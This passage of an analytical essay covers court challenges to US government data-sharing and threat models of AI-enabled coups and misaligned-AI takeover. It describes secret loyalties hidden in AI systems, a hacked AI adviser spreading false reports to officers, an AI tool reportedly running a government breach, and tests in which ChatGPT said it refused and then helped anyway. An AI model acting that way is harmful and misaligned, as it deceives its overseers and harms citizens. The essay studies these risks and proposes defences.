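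Alston and Carugati offer a theory of why the United States might become steadily more legible to the state even if its courts were fair. Legislatures and judges sometimes allow the state to see too much and sometimes too little, but in Alston and Carugati's view, the first error is harder to reverse. Officials who are wrongly stopped from collecting data can collect it later, once a higher court or a new law permits it, whereas data they were wrongly allowed to collect still exists after a court rules that they should never have had it.

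They give three reasons why corrections fall short. First, officials go on arresting and deporting people while a case proceeds. Second, a ruling usually limits future collection but leaves existing copies untouched. Third, information spreads to agencies that the ruling does not bind. Their main example is the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which was under way by 2006. The public learned of it in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015. Even the narrower system that replaced it collected more than 434 million records in 2018 under one of its two provisions.

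They also state the claim mathematically. If O(t) is the level of opacity at time t, the delay and leakage make dO/dt negative, so opacity falls. If new technology arrives ever faster while courts do not speed up, d²O/dt² is also negative, and opacity falls faster and faster. Nobody has measured O, so the equations are a statement of the theory and not a result. Two years of lawsuits cannot show an acceleration, but they can be used to test the claim about which errors last.

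| Records joined or sought | What courts did | What happened to data already shared |
|---|---|---|
| Federal personnel files | Halted DOGE's access after five months; ruled it unlawful after 21 | Judge has yet to decide |
| Social Security files (DOGE) | Blocked access; Supreme Court restored it within three months | Plaintiffs are gathering evidence on its use |
| Taxpayers' addresses | Blocked further sharing after three months | A second judge barred ICE from using it |
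| Medicaid records | Blocked ICE's use in 20 states; later allowed basic details | ICE may use basic details |
| Food aid records | Protected states that refused | Most other states had already complied |
| Voter lists in SAVE | Blocked after 13 months; Supreme Court revived the system after three more | States can again run checks |
| Voter rolls sent to the Justice Department | Struck down the policy; appeal pending | Barred from the national programme |

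Much of this fits the theory. The Supreme Court twice suspended a restriction within months, and another judge relaxed one he had imposed himself. In the SAVE case, Sooknanan refused to intervene in November 2025 because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, and states kept uploading voter records for another seven months before she ruled for the plaintiffs. Data is also hard to take back. According to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026), the plaintiffs in the OPM case still want DOGE's copies deleted. OPM's own director said in November 2025 that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, which may make its copies harder to trace.

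But two rulings restricted the use of data that the government already held, which is rare according to the theory. One bars the Justice Department from using its stock of voter rolls in the national programme, and in the other a judge barred ICE from using the tax addresses. Neither ruling can erase what an officer has already read or undo an arrest, but they show that a court can block the use of a file as well as its collection. The Privacy Act is itself a correction that has lasted more than fifty years, and most of these plaintiffs would have had a weaker case without it.

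Deciding what counts as an error is a harder problem. Alston and Carugati mean a departure from the balance that citizens would choose through a representative process, and they admit that citizens want both privacy and enforcement. Someone who thinks SAVE protects elections would say that the June ruling was the error and the Supreme Court corrected it. The court record cannot settle who was right, but either way it supports the narrower point that a ban is easy to lift and a disclosure is hard to reverse.

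### A lawful change at the centre

This case supports the fourth step of the capture argument, that whoever holds the office can use the records. OPM gave DOGE's staff access within weeks of the inauguration, based on their appointment and an instruction from the agency's leaders. They didn't have to steal a scanner or force anyone to give up a password. An elected government is entitled to direct its agencies, so this alone does not make the case a capture in any sinister sense. But a president who meant to stay in power unlawfully would start with the same access.

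Officials who objected mostly had to leave. The acting head of Social Security left in February 2025 after a dispute over DOGE's access, and the acting head of the IRS resigned after the agreement with ICE. Others replaced them, as the third step of the argument predicts for salaried officials.

State election officials were harder to replace. They kept the voter rolls, and many were elected by voters in their own states. Michigan's secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson, refused to hand over sensitive data, and a federal appeals court ruled two to one that she did not have to. In August the court declined to rehear the case, according to the State of Michigan's *Federal Court Denies Request to Rehear Dismissal of DOJ Lawsuit* (2026). Dispersed records thus gave protection, which in Michigan came before any data was transferred, when it was most useful.

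This protection covered only people whose state wanted to refuse. Voters in the 18 or more states that complied depended on their own lawsuits. According to the State Democracy Research Initiative, suits in South Carolina and Nebraska delayed the transfers but did not prevent them, and one in Alaska began only after the state had sent its list. A president whose allies ran most states would have met much less resistance.

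The courts slowed the government further, but only because it mostly obeyed them. Courts also depend on officials to describe honestly what they are doing with the data. According to the Brennan Center, a judge in Oregon wrote that the usual presumption that the Justice Department could be "taken at its word" no longer held. When judges cannot trust the government's account, they have to order searches and testimony, which takes months.

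A lawful government can also change the law. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census returns for the duration of the war, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. These people had answered the 1940 census under a promise of secrecy.

Trump's term ends in January 2029. The next president will inherit the link between SAVE and Social Security, and any lists of adult citizens, unless a court or Congress removes them. That president may want to use them to find different people.

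## The argument that a readable society is easier for an AI system or a small group to take over

Rulers who captured or built central files have always needed other people to act on the files. The German occupiers relied on Dutch policemen, the authorities in Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials to visit families, and Myanmar's soldiers still bring ward officials when they search homes. Some of these people let suspects go, took bribes or entered false answers. Two analyses published in 2025 consider what could happen if rulers could use AI for this work instead of people.

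### States that can do without their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens can vote and protest, but they also pay taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the army. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people in his police force, and they may refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows him. Governments that live on oil money can do without most taxes and use the oil income to keep the elite and the army loyal, so ordinary people have less influence over them.

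AI could put many more governments in this position. If it did most of the work in the economy, taxes on its profits could replace taxes on wages. If it also ran the security forces, the government could watch people more closely and stop unrest before it became a threat. AI might even draft and interpret laws that people could not understand without its help. All this could happen without anyone planning it, because governments would adopt AI to keep up with rival states and save money, and because AI systems, if properly controlled, do not take bribes or build up power of their own.

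Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who seize power deliberately. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three dangers:

1. The head of a government, army or company could replace staff with AI systems trained to obey him personally.
2. An AI developer could hide loyalty to himself in systems that others then put to use, much as a spy conceals his employer.
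3. A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves.

The three can combine. In one invented scenario, Nathan Reeves runs a government AI project and replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them make each new generation secretly obedient to him. The army buys drones and tanks that run on these systems, and Reeves eventually orders robots to surround the White House. He wouldn't need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

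Surveillance plays only a small part in this analysis. Governments often have legal powers they seldom use because they lack staff. A leader with cheap AI labour could use those powers fully and enforce neglected laws only against his opponents. Police in Hotan did something similar by hand when they searched ten years of residents' lives for pretexts to detain them.

In April 2025, no existing AI came close to having these abilities. Forethought's 2026 follow-up article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, notes that the US government had reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in its raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in Iran. These uses help officers rather than replace soldiers, but they bring AI into the institution where a coup would be most dangerous. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Davidson, *What if Humans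 Weaponize Superintelligence*, puts the likelihood of AI-enabled coups at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years. This figure is a judgement, because nobody has yet staged such a coup.

### Adding legibility to the argument

The claim that good records make a country easier to take over is an inference from reading the two analyses alongside Scott. Neither analysis makes that argument or builds on his work.

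Central records and machine reading can replace much of what local intermediaries knew, but a usurper still needs people to act on that information, for example by making arrests. The two 2025 analyses explain how AI could replace those people too. If the same systems held the records, interpreted them and carried out the decisions, whoever controlled those systems might be able to rule without winning over clerks, police or local notables.

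Suppose a new ruler wants to break a rail strike. Without records, he has to find someone who knows the organisers. With the railway's payroll, he can get the strikers' names and addresses, but he still needs police to visit them and drivers to run the trains. With AI throughout the government and the railway, he could order a system to identify the organisers from their messages, freeze their bank accounts and run the trains itself. Forethought expects strikes and civil disobedience to become much less effective once AI can replace the people who take part.

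The ruler would also face fewer refusals. In December 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. Suppose that a plot needs ten commanders, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11 per cent.

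Now suppose that ten copies of one AI model replace the commanders, and that the model also has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. Copies given the same order will probably all respond in the same way, so the plot's chance of success is close to 80 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are less independent than in this example. But replacing many people with copies of one system can still remove a safeguard, even if each copy is as likely to refuse as the person it replaced.

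### An official, a company and an AI system

How useful existing records would be depends on who is trying to take power.

| Who controls the systems | Records available at the start | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A head of government | Government files, and data the government can buy or demand | People or AI systems that will carry out unlawful orders |
| The head of an AI company | The company's own data, and whatever customers let it see | Authority over government files, and armed force |
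| A misaligned AI system | Whatever its users have connected it to | Legal authority, and secure control of the computers it runs on |

A head of government gains the most from a legible society. His appointees can get into government files through the agencies he directs, as DOGE's staff did within weeks of the 2025 inauguration. They can start using them before any court decides whether the access was lawful, and long before anyone calls his actions a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a leader uses AI to watch the population and prosecute selected opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign country and claims emergency powers.

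A company executive would depend less on such records at first. In another scenario, a chief executive whose robots run a huge industrial base orders them to build tiny drones, which he uses against key military and government officials. He would need to locate perhaps a few hundred people to do this, and would need a register of everyone else only later, if he wanted to govern them.

Someone trying to take over a country might also be able to steal its files without holding any office there. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, cites reports that attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into Mexican government systems and take data on more than 100 million people. The tool planned and carried out most of the campaign. However, a stolen copy starts to go out of date at once, because people will not report their new addresses to the thief.

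Suppliers can also see some of what their customers do. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China after seeing that their users had asked ChatGPT to debug software for finding human rights protests on social media. But government contracts often require the supplier to keep no data, which stops a company from spying on a ministry but also from noticing that the ministry is using its product unlawfully.

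*AI-enabled coups*, a forum post by a co-author of the coup report, argues that the report's scenarios translate largely "like-for-like" to a takeover by a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, hidden instructions could make military drones serve an AI system's aims, just as they could make drones obey an executive.

An AI system could also gain control without a coup. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, distinguishes the right to decide from the power to control what the decision-maker sees. In Tang China, emperors used court eunuchs as messengers to send military orders faster than the civil service could. The eunuchs gradually came to choose which reports reached the emperor first. An AI system that finds documents, ranks them and drafts a minister's decision is in a similar position. The minister still signs, but checking the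 evidence takes far longer than approving a polished draft, so he depends on the system as an outsider depends on a local intermediary.

A minister may eventually be unable to switch off an AI system without causing serious harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, after losing any workable way to manage without it. If a pensions office has dismissed its clerks and only the AI system can match payments to people, turning it off could leave pensioners without money. An official or a company that controlled the system could exploit the same dependence.

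Researchers disagree about whether human leaders would lose power along with ordinary citizens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that states may stop serving most citizens, but argues that power would then pass to a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. According to the notes, truthful AI advisers would warn these people that they were about to lose control, and they could agree to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that competition pushes each country and company to hand over more decisions to AI. Competition could explain why leaders delegate a great deal, but not why they would give up the last of their power while an honest adviser was warning them against it. The notes are more convincing on this point, provided that the AI is not misaligned. Someone who is neither a leader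 nor an owner might find the two outcomes hard to tell apart.

### Would a very capable AI need the records?

A very capable AI system might build its own picture of a society by working out where people live and whom they trust from their posts, phone signals and camera footage. On this view, a country without a population register would be almost as exposed to takeover as one with a perfect register.

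But the system would still need data. Somebody would have to connect it to the cameras, phone networks and banks, or it would have to break into them. It would learn little about the Karen villagers who hid from Myanmar's army in groups of seven households, unless it could watch them from the air. Official records also make other data more useful, because an address or identity number can show that three accounts belong to the same person.

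Existing records also save time. The first days of a coup may decide whether it succeeds, and a usurper who already had the addresses of every judge, officer and union leader could act against them before they organised. If he stayed in power for several years, an AI system could fill many of the gaps in poor records, so having good records at the start would matter less.

The objection therefore applies more strongly to long-established regimes than to new ones. It also means that limiting only government registers would do little to protect people. In a country full of phones and cameras, most people would still be easy to find even if officials deleted the population register.

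Forethought writes in its follow-up, about tools that protect citizens' privacy, "It's hard to target and influence what you can't see", which is close to Scott's reasoning. It adds that such tools would not help against a sudden takeover with advanced military technology, but could matter a lot if a leader gradually removed checks on his power. Legibility is thus more relevant to a president dismantling the courts over five years than to the use of drones in the Reeves scenario.

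### Knowledge and enforcement

Myanmar's army has the names of many people it cannot reach, and an AI system with a perfect list would also be unable to reach them if nobody acted on the list.

Some punishments no longer require anyone to visit the person being punished. Canadian banks froze protesters' accounts in 2022, and a government that controlled the relevant systems could also cancel a passport or stop a benefit remotely. These measures can make life very hard for people who depend on official services and digital payments, but they have less effect on someone who grows food and trades in cash.

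For arrests and searches, the ruler would need either people or machines. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run in 2025 and could cost less than $1 after mass production. At $1 an hour, running one continuously would cost

24 hours × 365 days × $1 = $8,760 a year,

compared with about $158,000 at the earlier price. A million such robots would cost less than $9 billion a year, which a large state could easily afford. The estimate concerns cost, though, and Forethought acknowledged that robots needed significant technical progress before they could match people at every task.

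Even if such machines existed, the ruler would still need records to identify dissidents. Without records, an army of robots could occupy a city, but it could not pick out one dissident among a million residents and would have to treat them all alike, as Myanmar's air force does when it bombs a village. Records would let the ruler leave most people alone, which would give those people a reason to obey.

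Kulveit and colleagues' account also implies that a ruler would want the records for a different purpose. Scott's states counted people mainly to use them as taxpayers, labourers and soldiers. A state that lived on AI profits and had robot soldiers would have much less reason to know how large a family's harvest was or how many sons it had. It would mostly want to know who might cause trouble. It might keep very good files on opponents and neglect the records that help it deliver healthcare.

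### Separate offices that share one supplier

American states that kept their own voter rolls could refuse a federal demand for them. But if every state used the same company's AI system to manage its roll, someone who controlled or hacked that system might get all the rolls without asking the states.

Forethought makes this argument about armies. If one company's AI is much better than its rivals at designing weapons, that company's systems may design most of them and reuse the same software. A few flaws could then make most of the arsenal vulnerable. In another scenario, which involves no autonomous weapons, plotters hack an AI adviser that officers have come to rely on. They use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed because people think resistance is hopeless, so a false report from a trusted system could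 help this one succeed.

Using several suppliers reduces this risk only if no single supplier's systems are enough for a coup. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of an army's AI systems, and each supplier's systems independently have an 80 per cent chance of obeying an unlawful order. If the plotters need all three, their chance is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. If they need only one, it is

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, or more than 99 per cent.

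With a single supplier it would have been 80 per cent. Adding suppliers can therefore make a coup easier if a third of the army can succeed while the rest does nothing. Forethought wants the military balanced so that no supplier could enable a coup by subverting the share it supplies. It also wants the suppliers to use models from several AI developers, since three weapons firms that all used one developer's model would share that model's weaknesses.

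### Citizens who read the government

Citizens can also use AI to monitor the government. In its follow-up, Forethought proposes automated trackers for executive orders and government purchases, and systematic requests for public records. It also suggests that AI auditors check logs of how officials use AI. AI systems produce records automatically and often write out their reasoning, so they could be easier to audit than human officials. Easier auditing would help because a takeover usually depends on secrecy.

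*All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher, argues for spreading AI's power as widely as possible. It says no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a well-meaning AI system. The essay acknowledges that the United States faced real Soviet spies during the McCarthy period and real terrorists when the National Security Agency expanded its surveillance, but says giving up freedom was not worth it in either case.

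But governments would have an advantage over citizens in using these tools. An intelligence agency can search a journalist's public posts and buy her location data, but she cannot search classified files, even with an excellent language model. The agency may also have a better model. According to Forethought, a recent executive order gives parts of the US government access to the newest models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

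Better administration can make a government's mistakes harder to see. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. He suggests such governments deal with failures internally before the public hears of them. They may also have fewer failures, and these data cannot separate the two explanations.

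Citizens who find evidence of abuse still need a court, a legislature or an election in which to use it. AI tools would therefore be most useful while those institutions work.

### What would interrupt a takeover, and what it would cost

Five proposals would each make some part of a takeover harder, though all of them also hinder ordinary government.

| Proposal | What becomes harder for a captor | Cost to public services | Cost to law enforcement |
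|---|---|---|---|
| Collect less data | Finding people in inherited files | People must prove the same facts repeatedly, and some miss help they are due | Fewer leads, and less evidence about past events |
| Keep files with separate holders | Joining everything with one order | Slower checks and more undetected fraud | Separate requests or warrants for each file |
| Encrypt messages and files | Reading them without the key | Someone who loses a key may lose the data | Officers with a valid warrant may be unable to read evidence |
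| Use several AI suppliers | Controlling every office through one company or flaw | More contracts, testing and training | Tools that may not work well together |
| Train AI to refuse unlawful orders | Getting the systems to act | Mistaken refusals, and delays while people review them | Legitimate searches that resemble persecution |

In the United States, proposals to collect less data focus on the data the government buys. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, argue that existing law does not protect people from AI searches of agencies' huge datasets. Jeramie Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, urged Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' data without a warrant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal on 10 June 2026, according to the Foundation for American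 Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026).

Two days later, part of the main US law on foreign intelligence surveillance expired, because the House of Representatives had rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Privacy was one reason, but Democrats were also refusing to renew the powers until President Trump replaced the acting director of national intelligence. The vote limited future collection but did not by itself delete the data agencies already had. Collecting less also has a drawback, since agencies use the same powers to follow foreign spies and terrorists.

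Encryption helps only if the captor does not get the key. If a ministry encrypts its population register and keeps the key, whoever takes over the ministry can open the register. End-to-end encryption protects messages better because only the people in the conversation hold the keys, but it does not necessarily hide who wrote to whom, and a captor can still seize an unlocked phone. The same tools can also conceal collusion, as Forethought acknowledges. A private messaging service would be as useful to officers planning a coup as to people planning to resist it.

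A government with several AI suppliers can drop one that fails, but it can also drop one that refuses a request. Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon's Fight With Anthropic* reports that the Defense Department was to phase out Claude over six months. The delay suggests even a government with other suppliers may find it hard to leave one quickly. That difficulty might give some influence to the supplier, but also to a hacker or a misaligned system.

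Getting AI systems to refuse reliably is difficult. Between March and May 2026, Hussain tested ChatGPT with 110 prompts about surveillance. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55 plainly worded requests, and with 40 of 55 that used tricks to get around its safeguards. Sometimes it said it was refusing and then supplied the instructions anyway. The prompts were chosen to show what kinds of help the system might give, so these figures don't measure how often it would help a typical user. Some prompts described tasks with ordinary uses, such as running facial recognition across several cameras.

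An AI system that reliably followed the law would still have to decide what the law was. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may give opposite answers. Forethought considers training systems to follow a committee's interpretation, but points out that the committee could then stage a coup itself. A new ruler may also be able to change the law first. Order 6/1941, a decree in the occupied Netherlands, required Jews to register. An AI system trained only to obey the rules in force might have processed the forms as diligently as the municipal clerks did.

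Forethought therefore suggests some limits that do not depend on an AI system's legal judgement. Large military operations could require approval from several officials, and autonomous weapons could have a separate off-switch under human control. More speculatively, a country could forbid AI weapons from firing on its own citizens, so that only human soldiers would deal with an insurrection. The soldiers could then still refuse orders, but they would be exposed to danger that machines could have faced.

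Governments could preserve a similar check in civilian offices by keeping enough trained staff to work without the AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems and tested procedures for switching to them, and Niu wants deliberate pauses in which people can examine the evidence behind a decision. These measures would return some power to the clerks whom automation was supposed to replace. But clerks cost money, work slowly and sometimes take bribes, as people in Myanmar have experienced.

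Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a restriction disadvantages those who follow it, the stronger their incentive to evade it. A country that kept human clerks and soldiers while its rivals replaced theirs with AI might fall behind economically and militarily. The researchers therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and think the success of these limits depends on agreement between countries.
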